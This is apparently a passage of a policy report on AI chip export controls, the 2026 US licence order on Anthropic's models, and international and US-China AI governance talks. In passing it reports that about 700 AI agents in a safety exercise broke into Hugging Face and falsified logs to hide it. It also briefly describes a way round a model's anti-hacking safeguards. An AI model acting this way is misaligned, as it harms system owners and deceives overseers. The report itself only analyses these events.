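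In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, provided they met security and reporting requirements. If each GB300 counts as one B300, each company could buy about 2 billion TPP, roughly two and a half times what the Diffusion Rule would have allowed a whole country by default.

G42 and Humain have little choice but to buy American chips. Huawei reportedly offered the region only a few thousand older chips in 2025 because it can't meet demand at home. The danger for Washington is that a data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips could secretly serve Chinese users, or that a Gulf government could use its investments in the United States to bargain for looser conditions. The Gulf states cooperate in exchange for access to American chips, and they may want to renegotiate if Chinese chips become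 plentiful.

### Malaysia and Singapore

Malaysia and Singapore earn money from Chinese demand for American chips by renting out computing and by serving as transit points for goods. In Nvidia's financial year to January 2025, customers billed in Singapore provided 18 per cent of its revenue, but less than 2 per cent of shipments went there. Most of this gap is innocent, because multinational companies often pay from a Singapore office, but it also makes misdirected shipments harder to spot.

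Singapore and Malaysia both help Washington up to a point. Singapore does not generally enforce other countries' unilateral controls, but says it will not let companies use its territory to evade them. In 2025 it charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading suppliers about who would use servers that may have contained Nvidia chips. Since July 2025, Malaysia has required exporters to get a permit and give 30 days' notice before sending on American AI chips. Shortly before the American rule on remote access in November 2026, its trade minister said that data centres would also have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA.

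Disclosure would help because a data centre's declared chips could be checked against its power use. A running H100 needs about 700 watts, and more with cooling, so a data centre that declares 10,000 of them should draw at least seven megawatts. If it draws only two, many of the chips may be switched off or somewhere else. The check cannot show who is using the chips that are there.

The November rule is a greater burden on Malaysia because it affects a legal business. Carnegie's Noah Tan had warned in May that controls on rental would cost host countries revenue and extend American authority over infrastructure on their soil. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) puts American cloud companies' investment in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand at more than $21 billion. The three governments have reason to resent the rule because of that investment, but more reason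 to avoid a dispute over it.

Operators began to adjust immediately. Mint reports that the Malaysian arm of Damac, a Dubai data-centre company that supplies infrastructure for Alibaba, cancelled a $49 million land purchase the day after the rule took effect. It had announced the deal four days earlier, and lost its deposit. Some operators had expected such a rule and written contracts that let them cut off Chinese customers if American controls changed. Mint also finds that local governments generally cooperate with American inspectors because they want to keep American business.

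In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would install 3,000 Huawei Ascend chips for a national AI system, but her office withdrew the statement within a day or so. Tan thinks the cost of checking customers could push some data centres towards Chinese equipment, but adds that Chinese suppliers have a severe shortage of chips for export. While that shortage lasts, a country that broke with Washington would lose access to the best chips and get few Chinese ones to replace them.

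The rental business also extends to countries that Washington doesn't regard as risky. Tan mentions a $1.2 billion deal in which Tencent got access to 15,000 Nvidia B200s through a Japanese cloud provider. Under the November rule's measure, those chips total about 540 million TPP, which is 45 times the limit if they are in one data centre or linked ones. Japanese providers, too, will have to give up some Chinese customers or ask BIS for licences.

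### Offering partners something

The Trump administration has also tried to make siding with America more attractive. In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a partnership to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea signed early, and Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India joined in the following months. The Netherlands attended the launch but did not sign then.

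Members hope for investment, joint projects and a supply chain that China cannot cut off. The founding declaration is not binding and, unlike CoCom, gives no member a veto over another's exports. The group may still help the controls indirectly. A Japanese company that can get rare earths from Australia has less to fear from Chinese retaliation, which makes it easier for Tokyo to resist pressure from China. However, new mines and refineries take years to build, and China can stop its exports immediately.

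President Trump created the American AI Exports Program by executive order in July 2025. Under the program, groups of American companies assemble complete packages of chips, data-centre equipment, models, security and applications for foreign buyers. The Commerce Department selects some of these packages for diplomatic help and government finance, such as loans and guarantees. The program applies Jensen Huang's argument about dependence to friendly countries. This approach has a better chance of working there than in China, because most of these governments aren't trying to replace American chips with their own.

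A customer that buys the whole package will depend on American companies for years, so the offer's value depends on how confident the customer is that Washington will not cut it off. In June 2026, Washington imposed something close to such a cutoff.

### The letter about Mythos and Fable

On the evening of Friday 12 June 2026, BIS sent Anthropic a letter about its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It required a licence before Anthropic could provide either model to any foreign person, anywhere in the world. BIS had used the same kind of letter to stop Nvidia's H20 sales in 2025. As Graylin and Rosenwasser point out, this was the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model instead of the chips that train it. (The Diffusion Rule's control on model weights never came into force.)

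Under American export law, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export. The order therefore covered foreigners living there, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not sort hundreds of millions of users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The letter did not explain the government's security concern in detail. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company understood that officials had learned of a way round Fable's safeguards against misuse for hacking. The method was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic had seen the method reveal only minor flaws that were already known, and said other public models could find them too. It agreed that governments should be able to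 block unsafe models, but wanted a legal process with clear rules.

On 26 June, a second letter exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos, the more specialised model, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. On 30 June, a third letter removed the requirement for both Mythos and Fable, 18 days after it began (quoted in Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Fable returned worldwide on 1 July with tighter safeguards. According to Bove (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had used the time to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests.

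Allied governments had no warning. The G7 leaders met in France three days after the order, and Washington refused Britain's request for an exemption, according to DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026). President Macron said France would not buy American models "if overnight, you can just flip the switch". Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, concluded that countries should not rely on a few American providers, Fortune (2026) reported. The European Commission's spokesperson said emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*.

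Few of the leaders dismissed the danger. Macron called it a "good thing" that Washington recognised the risk of such models, though he found the response "strictly nationalist", according to SecurityWeek. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, praised American efforts to make AI companies act responsibly. The leaders wanted to be included in the American system on terms they could rely on. They discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give selected countries or companies access to advanced models, as Stargardter reported from the summit in *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*.

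By 1 July the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

### What the letter did to trust

CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues that the ban made the United States look like an unreliable supplier and helped Chinese open-weight models, which nobody can switch off from abroad. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* also expects some countries to turn to Chinese AI. Figures on lost customers would be better evidence than these predictions. A bank or ministry that switched to a Chinese model would be using one that is six to nine months behind. It could keep the version it had downloaded, but Beijing could restrict the next one.

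European researchers disagreed about what to do. In statements published by the Science Media Center and reported by The Decoder, Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich called for an "Airbus moment", a joint investment in European models and chips. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute doubted that Europe could build a competitor to Mythos. He preferred contracts for access, tied to data-centre investment and backed by the threat of trade measures. Röttger's case is stronger in the short run, since Clemens Fuest of Germany's ifo Institute estimates that Europe has less than 5 per cent of the world's AI infrastructure and the United States has 75 per cent.

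Woodward and Rogoyski compare allies' reliance on American AI to their reliance on GPS. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and could still deny the service in a crisis after that. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington. This suggests that allies will pay for a substitute even if the supplier rarely uses its power to restrict access. But a navigation system stays useful for decades once it is in orbit, while a European frontier model would need replacing within a year. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend cheaper protection for most countries, such as guaranteed access, shared regional computing and the ability to run open-weight models at home.

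### The complaint and the reply

The allies' best argument is that Washington asks them for lasting sacrifices while it changes its own policy at will. An ally that gives up a market cannot be sure that American companies won't be selling there a year later. Washington wants the Dutch to give up sales and service contracts in China for good. In the same year, the Commerce Department approved the sale of nearly 880,000 American AI chips to Chinese buyers and cut allies off from two American models without consulting them.

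American supporters of the MATCH Act reply that partial controls let China buy what it needs from whichever country is slowest to act, while companies in stricter countries lose business. The bill's lead House sponsor wants the allies to "move in lockstep", according to the Office of Rep. Baumgartner. The bill also puts negotiation first, and many of the foreign machines contain American technology. ASML's EUV light sources, for instance, come from its subsidiary in San Diego. Supporters could add that the allies rely on American forces for their defence and would also suffer from a stronger Chinese military.

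This is a good answer on the need for common rules, but it does not address the complaint about unpredictability. The defence bill would partly address that complaint by banning Blackwell sales by law for at least 18 months, so the United States would give up a market too. Promising allies notice and exemptions before the next model restriction would do more to address it.

The allies will probably comply with the controls for the next few years, even if they are angry. ASML cannot quickly replace its American parts, Samsung needs BIS's approval to equip its Chinese factories, and Malaysian data centres have no other source of chips on the scale they need. The longer-term risk is that companies design American technology out of their products. This happened after 1999, when the United States began to treat commercial satellites as munitions. A European manufacturer advertised satellites free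 of controlled American parts, and China launched several of them on its own rockets.

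## What China's presence and absence have changed in international forums

Allied governments mostly follow the United States on chip controls, but at the 2025 Paris AI summit many of them joined China in signing a statement that the United States refused to sign. Since 2023, China has accepted most of the broad international statements on AI and stayed out of the more specific ones. This is consistent with the fear that China will accept only vague agreements. However, the vaguest summit statements date from 2025 and 2026, after the hosts had shifted their focus from safety to economic development and the United States had begun to oppose international rules.

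The table lists the main texts from meetings that China attended. REAIM is a series of summits on the responsible use of AI by armed forces.

| Text | China | United States | Most specific point |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM call to action, February 2023 | Yes | Yes | General principles for military AI |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Yes | Yes | Joint study of extreme risks |
| Bletchley statement on testing, November 2023 | No | Yes | Tests before and after a model's release |
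| US-led UN resolution, March 2024 | Yes | Yes | Safe and trustworthy AI |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | No | Yes | Thresholds for severe risk |
| Chinese-led UN resolution, July 2024 | Yes | Yes | Help for poorer countries |
| REAIM blueprint, September 2024 | No | Yes | Practical steps for military AI |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | Yes | No | Support for a UN panel and dialogue |
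| REAIM document, February 2026 | No | No | Human responsibility for AI weapons |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | Yes | Yes | Voluntary projects |

### Two agreements at Bletchley Park

Before the first AI summit in November 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's invitation to China divided his party. His predecessor Liz Truss asked him to withdraw it, arguing in a letter quoted in *UK insists on inviting China to AI get-together* that Beijing sees AI "as a means of state control and a tool for national security". She wanted Britain to work with its allies, according to Chatham House's *Balancing China’s role in the UK’s AI agenda* (2023). In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Sunak replied that a serious strategy had to start by engaging all the leading AI powers.

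On the first day of the AI Safety Summit, 28 countries, including China and the United States, agreed with the European Union on a text that the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The governments acknowledged that the most advanced models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or not, and were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, but left each country to make its own policies.

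On the second day, a smaller group of ten countries, the EU and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind discussed how to test new models, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). They agreed that models need to be tested for dangerous capabilities before and after release. The governments also planned to share results where they safely could and to develop common methods.

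China is not on that list, yet its science ministry said that Vice Minister Wu Zhaohui attended the meeting. Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023) reports that Britain did not name him as a participant and that he was not in the group photograph. Britain's deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, had said that some sessions were for "like-minded countries". China did not back the testing agreement, and its ministry declined to say why, so it is unclear whether Britain excluded China from the agreement or China chose not to join.

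Bletchley offers the best comparison of a group that included China with one that did not, because the host, the subject and the week were the same. The smaller group, without China, agreed to do more, but its statement on testing never mentions catastrophe, so the larger group's warning was starker. Governments could therefore name the danger with China present. China's presence may have kept them from agreeing what to do about it, or Britain may never have tried to get China's agreement on testing. Governments also did not need China's consent to plan tests of the companies' models, because nearly all the companies in the room were American.

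### Seoul

The hosts of the Seoul summit in May 2024 invited China to the ministers' meeting but not to the leaders' session, according to CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*. The leaders' group was the ten countries from the second day of the Bletchley summit, plus the EU. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued a longer statement. China took part in the talks but did not sign the statement, Landi (2024) reports in *Nations agree to develop shared risk thresholds for AI*.

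The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces all the texts. The ministers described two severe risks. A model might help terrorists or other non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons, or it might escape human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They planned to work out thresholds at which such risks become severe and hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit, in Paris.

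This was more precise than anything in the Bletchley Declaration. The signatories included non-democracies such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. China did not sign, but Brazil and Ireland, which had also been at Bletchley, did not sign individually either, although the EU's signature partly covers Ireland.

China's absence may not be why the text became sharper. The ministers may have settled on a sharper text first, and China may then have declined to sign it. The leaders' declaration, which China had no part in, is vaguer about danger than the Bletchley Declaration and treats safety, innovation and inclusivity as related goals. The leaders did promise to protect "democratic values", a phrase that the Bletchley Declaration lacks, though China had accepted references to human rights there.

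### Paris and New Delhi

France called its February 2025 summit the AI Action Summit. French officials had told CSIS in 2024 that safety would be one of five topics, so the shift away from a focus on safety began before President Trump returned to office. Nearly 60 countries, including China, signed the final statement. The statement, published in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025), praises the work at Bletchley and Seoul and notes the voluntary commitments made there. It omits the thresholds that ministers had planned in Seoul.

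Britain and the United States both refused to sign the statement, apparently for opposite reasons. Twycross (2025), a British minister, told a member of the House of Lords that it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. The American government gave no formal reason, according to the Law Gazette. But BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reports that Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry".

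*We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, suggests that Britain's refusal to sign the Paris text could be read as a defence of the Bletchley agenda. If so, Britain found the text too weak, while the other country that had done most to start the summits had lost interest in strengthening it. There is no sign that France weakened the text to satisfy China.

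India's summit a year later attracted far more support. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported that 86 countries and two international organisations had endorsed the New Delhi Declaration when it came out. The Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 87 countries, including China, the United States, Britain, Russia and Iran.

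They could all accept it because it committed them to almost nothing. The text uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never mentions safety, although it calls for secure and trustworthy AI. Most of its sections concern access, skills, science and economic growth. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) concludes that Washington may support voluntary cooperation even though it opposes formal global governance.

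Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, told the other delegations that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). He argued that focusing on speculative risks protects established companies and keeps poorer countries out of the AI economy. Many developing countries share the concern about being kept out, which may help explain why the summit in India still produced a text that both they and Washington could endorse.

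### The United Nations

In 2024 the United States and China each supported the other's resolution on AI in the UN General Assembly. The United States spent months negotiating the first, on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, with more than 120 countries, including China, Russia and Cuba, according to The Durango Herald. DW's *UN General Assembly adopts first AI resolution* (2024) reports that China was among its 123 co-sponsors when the Assembly adopted it in March.

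In July 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on closing the gap in AI between rich and poor countries. Digital Watch's *UNGA Resolution on enhancing international cooperation on AI* (2024) lists early co-sponsors that were mostly developing countries and included no G7 member. But the United States supported the resolution before the vote, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding, and both the Chinese text and the earlier American one leave out military uses, so each government got international backing for its own priority while giving up little.

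The exchange did not last. In August 2025 the Assembly agreed by consensus to set up a scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, both of which China supports. In February 2026 it approved the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Kratsios complained later that month that the Dialogue maintained "a general atmosphere of fear". The Dialogue still went ahead in July, and Graylin and colleagues describe it as the first meeting of all UN members devoted to AI governance. However, the UN cannot make American developers follow the advice of either body.

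The International AI Safety Report covers extreme risks more fully than most of the negotiated texts. All the countries at Bletchley, including China, agreed to support it, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). Governments nominate experts to advise on the report, but the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and a team of independent researchers write it, and no government can veto its findings. The 2026 edition discusses tests for dangerous capabilities and commitments by developers to take particular precautions if a model passes a threshold. Governments had left that subject out of the Paris statement a year earlier. A forum can therefore include China without letting it weaken the result, at least when the result is a scientific assessment that commits nobody to act.

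### Military AI

China and the United States both endorsed the call to action at the first REAIM summit, in The Hague in February 2023. At the second, in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries backed a more practical "blueprint", but WZDM reports that China and about 30 others did not. When asked why, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said only that China had sent a delegation and explained its principles.

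This repeats the pattern from the summits on civilian AI, where China accepted a general text and declined a more detailed one. At the third REAIM summit, in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a document on human responsibility for AI weapons, but neither China nor the United States did. Countries had been able to keep a more detailed text in 2024 by going ahead without China, but the 2026 document lacked the support of the two countries whose military AI matters most.

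### Forums that left China out

China could not join the G7 Hiroshima Process as a full participant because it is not in the G7. In October 2023, two days before Bletchley, the seven governments and the EU agreed on principles and a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, later created a form on which companies can choose to report how they apply the code, and introduced it at the Paris summit. Brookings found in March 2026 that a second version was in preparation. A small group had continued working on the details while the larger summits moved to other subjects.

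The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 European countries, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. It also let the United States, Japan, Canada, Israel and several Latin American countries join the negotiations, so China's absence was partly its own choice, though a treaty to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law was unlikely to attract China.

The convention is the only agreement discussed here that legally binds the states that ratify it, but governments weakened it without China's involvement. The United States and some others wanted it to apply mainly to public bodies, and the compromise lets each state decide how to deal with risks from private companies. The convention also exempts national security. The United States signed it under President Biden but has not ratified it.

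Leaders of ten countries and the EU chose to exclude China when they decided at the Seoul summit to create a network of AI safety institutes among "key partners". The same group had met on the second day of the Bletchley summit. The network's members have since compared testing methods and jointly tested AI models. China had no single national institute to send at the time, but the founders could have invited one of its state laboratories.

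The network's main weakness is that its members have no early access to Chinese models. The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 only after Moonshot had released it, so they could warn users but not stop the release. The lack of early access mattered less in 2023, when few people thought a Chinese model was close to the frontier.

### Were the texts weaker with China?

The texts agreed without China were usually more specific on practical measures than those it accepted in the same forums. The testing agreement, the Seoul thresholds and the REAIM blueprint are all examples. The groups without China also agreed on more. No forum that includes China has since adopted the testing arrangements from Bletchley or the reporting system from the Hiroshima Process.

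But the closed groups did not follow through on some of their agreements. The ministers in Seoul planned to have proposals on thresholds by the Paris summit, but the governments adopted none there. Specific commitments may achieve little more than vague ones if no one is responsible for carrying them out.

China signed both the 2023 Bletchley declaration, which warned of catastrophe, and the 2026 New Delhi declaration, which did not mention safety, so its presence also cannot explain why the warning disappeared. Between the two summits, the number of signatories tripled, the hosts changed and a new government took office in Washington. A summit with 87 countries would probably have produced a general text even if China had not attended.

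About ten texts, each from a different meeting or group, are too few to separate these causes. They do show that China has been willing to sign a statement about extreme AI risks, as it did at Bletchley. None of these summits offered China a binding limit, so the texts provide no good evidence on whether it would accept one. They also provide little evidence of how it would behave during an inspection or after an accident.

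### Did signatures change what anyone did?

The clearest change after the closed meeting at Bletchley was the creation of British and American institutes to test frontier models. Both governments had announced their institutes by the time of the summit, so the agreement probably strengthened existing plans. Both institutes have survived changes of government. The Trump administration renamed the American one CAISI, and Brookings reports that it still convened the international network in March 2026.

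In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results. President Trump cancelled that order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The Bletchley Declaration did not prevent this, and it was too vague for the United States to have broken it.

Chinese policies that resulted from signing an international declaration are just as hard to find. China's binding rules for generative AI took effect three months before the Bletchley summit. The voluntary Shanghai framework and the association of Chinese safety institutes came later, and international meetings probably gave Chinese researchers a reason to organise and some status at home. But Chinese developers still generally treat safety as a matter of compliance.

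Company pledges provide a better test because they had a deadline. At Seoul, 16 developers, including one Chinese company, Z.ai, pledged that before the Paris summit they would publish frameworks for managing severe risks. The law firm Freshfields considered it particularly significant that both Chinese and American companies took part.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already had such frameworks. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published theirs in the days around the deadline, which suggests that the pledge influenced them. Z.ai does not appear to have published one by the deadline. Some companies from other countries also missed it, and one Chinese signatory is too few to show how Chinese developers generally treat international promises. Still, the dated commitment gave outsiders something to check, which the government declarations did not.

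### The American withdrawal

The United States and China both belong to the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC). At their 2025 leaders' meeting in South Korea, APEC's 21 members adopted an AI initiative which, like all decisions by APEC leaders, was not binding. Regan (2025) reports in *China's Xi in the limelight at Pacific summit* that President Trump left before the meeting and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took his place, while President Xi used it to promote the future WAICO.

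Trump did attend the next meeting, in Shenzhen, and on 19 November 2026 he told the other leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. "We won't allow that to happen," he added, according to Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). He called AI "almost completely good" but said it had some bad elements that needed careful management. Xi urged the two countries to work together against AI security risks. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that the Chinese account of their talks mentions no specific safety mechanism.

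Trump objects to global rules but is still willing to work with chosen partners. Four days before his speech, the United States and nine other countries in its Pax Silica partnership signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technology and supply chains, according to ANI's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. Groups of like-minded countries therefore still have American support on security and trade, but less when they try to regulate developers.

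The American withdrawal has probably mattered more than China's participation. The United States has most of the leading developers and most of the compute, so an agreement without it does not cover the companies that build the strongest models. The United States also used to supply much of the pressure for specific commitments. Its negotiators led the first UN resolution and helped found the network of institutes, and no other government has taken over that role. China has accepted broad declarations under both American presidents, so its behaviour cannot explain the change after 2024.

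The argument has limits. France had begun to move the summits away from safety while Biden was still president, and developing countries would have asked for more attention to access and training in any case. China's role may also become more important as its models improve, because an agreement among Western governments would then cover a smaller share of the dangerous systems.

Switzerland will host the next AI summit, in Geneva in 2027. If American policy stays as it is, the governments there will probably have to choose between a voluntary text that both the United States and China can sign and a more demanding one without the United States.

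## Talks between Washington and Beijing, and their link to chip controls

President Trump rejects global rules for AI, but his administration has resumed direct talks about AI with China. Since 2024 the two governments have agreed that humans should decide on the use of nuclear weapons and that they should warn each other of AI incidents. They have also agreed orally that humans should be involved in major military operations. None of these agreements limits what either country may build. The talks have continued despite several new chip controls, but in 2025 trade negotiators exchanged one American export control for a Chinese one.

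### Geneva and Lima, 2024

President Biden and President Xi agreed at Woodside, California, in November 2023 that government experts should discuss the risks of advanced AI. The experts met once under Biden, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson* (2024) lists officials from the White House, the State and Commerce Departments, and six Chinese bodies, including the foreign ministry, the science ministry and the internet regulator. Each side explained how it manages AI risks, and the Americans also complained about the misuse of AI, including by China, but the statement mentions no agreement.

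The delegations were poorly matched. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent political and foreign-policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* explains that Beijing saw the talks partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, like earlier talks on climate, while Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing risk. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* criticises both sides, saying that generalists ran the talks and that neither team came from an institution able to test frontier models and act on the results.

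Geopolitechs reported in August 2024 that a Chinese account of talks between Foreign Minister Wang Yi and Biden's national security adviser pointed to a second round. That round did not take place before Biden left office.

The leaders achieved something more definite in Lima in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons and that both countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Pravda's *O jadrových zbraniach by nemala rozhodovať umelá inteligencia*, a Slovak report that quotes the White House text, noted that it was unclear whether further talks would follow. Neither government had to give up much, since neither was known to want AI to launch its missiles. In July 2026 the Asia Society still called the Lima statement the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries.

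### Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen, 2026

Trump and Xi agreed at their May 2026 summit in Beijing to start a new dialogue on AI. The two countries had held no official AI talks for two years, which Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, found remarkable given how fast the technology was developing. Beijing announced the dialogue as a formal result of the summit, but Washington had issued no matching statement by July, according to the Asia Society.

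Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the first session, held in New York in September, a few days before Xi's visit to Washington. Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to set up an "incident line" and would then discuss which dangers matter most, such as uncontrollable agents and hacking by non-state groups (*US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*).

The presidents confirmed this at their summit. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), names a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". According to the fact sheet, the two countries will hold another exchange by November and create a channel for SI incidents. China's foreign ministry described the same results but kept the term "AI". The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according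 to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi calls for closer coordination on safety risks and says AI must always remain under human control. The next day Bessent was more specific, saying the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement.

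Bessent also described the agreement first as covering "any military decisions", which would include a ship's defences firing automatically at an incoming missile, and then as covering "major" military operations, which probably would not. The word "involved" is also vague, since it could describe an officer who weighs the evidence or one who approves a computer's list of targets in a few seconds. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has said how it would apply the understanding or check the other's compliance. The Lima statement covers far fewer decisions, but it has a text that both governments can cite.

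It is unclear whether the second session of the dialogue took place. Taiwan's United Daily News reported on 21 November, in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, that the two sides had confirmed it for 27 November. Neither government appears to have announced by 5 December that the session was held. The Korea Times had expected the Shenzhen summit to serve as the November exchange, so Washington may consider its promise kept.

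The presidents' next chance to meet is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. In November the State Department announced that Xi would visit, but Beijing had not yet confirmed it, according to La Opinión's *EE.UU. anuncia visita de Xi Jinping para la cumbre del G20* (2026). In early December Trump told Fox News that Xi was coming (AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026)).

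### What the incident channel still lacks

If investigators traced a failure of a Chinese hospital's computers to an intrusion by an American company's AI agent, Beijing would need to know quickly whether it was an accident or an attack. Accidental intrusions already happen. During a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and falsified logs to hide what they had done, according to Reuters reporting cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, researcher Christopher LaRoche says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that a similar intrusion was not deliberate.

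A channel for this purpose needs a definition of an incident, so that both sides know when to use it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects it to cover serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Paul Triolo, a China technology specialist, would also include an agent that gets into websites or other systems without permission, which would produce many more calls. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. The channel will probably be more useful for accidents, because a government has far more reason to report an accident than its own attack.

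It also needs a named office at each end, with staff who understand the technology and can reach a decision-maker. The Asia Society's main finding is that neither government has one. In Washington, the testing body CAISI knows most about frontier models but has no power over their developers. The security agencies have more authority but less experience with such models. Bessent leads the dialogue, but his staff is small and the Treasury does not usually have a major role in AI policy. China's foreign ministry can speak for the country abroad, but it cannot give orders to the internet regulator, the security ministries or the armed forces.

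The third requirement is a duty to answer crisis calls. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined to speak to his American counterpart. A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union set a firmer rule by obliging each side to notify the other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of nuclear war.

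None of the three is public for the AI channel. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) found after the September summit that the White House had given no starting date, no list of incidents that would justify a call and no rule on what information to share. In his speech before Shenzhen, Bessent said of the channel only that the two sides had agreed to establish it. Officials may have settled more in private.

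Even a complete agreement would depend on what governments learn from their own companies. Triolo says each country would first have to require its large AI developers to report serious incidents to their own government. Otherwise, a government might learn from the victim that an American or Chinese AI agent had broken in.

A government that receives a warning must decide whether to believe it, because a state that had attacked on purpose could also claim it was an accident. The caller could support its story with the agent's logs and instructions, but these might reveal how the model works. Triolo therefore thinks the channel will last only if the two sides agree on how to protect sensitive information.

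### Scientists' own talks

Researchers from both countries have met more regularly than officials have. The best-known series of these meetings is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which gathered senior Chinese and Western scientists at Ditchley Park in England in 2023 and in Beijing and Venice in 2024. The Chinese signatories of its statements include Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University.

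At the Beijing meeting in March 2024, the scientists proposed "red lines" for AI. They said developers should not let a system copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help design weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks by itself, or deceive its makers. In Venice they called for international agreements on preparing for AI emergencies, two years before the governments announced their incident channel.

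Bessent's September 2026 list of dangers overlaps with these red lines, since it includes uncontrollable agents and hacking. The scientists may have helped both governments adopt common terms, but the agents' break-ins that year would have drawn attention to the same dangers anyway. According to the Asia Society, American officials, including those at CAISI, have not engaged seriously with Chinese safety researchers.

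Chinese participants mostly recommend small steps. A Tsinghua scholar quoted by the newsletter aisafetychina calls a sweeping agreement "unrealistic" and suggests technical exchanges on testing, exercises based on imagined accidents, and work on shared terms. Officials could use such exercises to find out where an incident channel would fail before they needed it.

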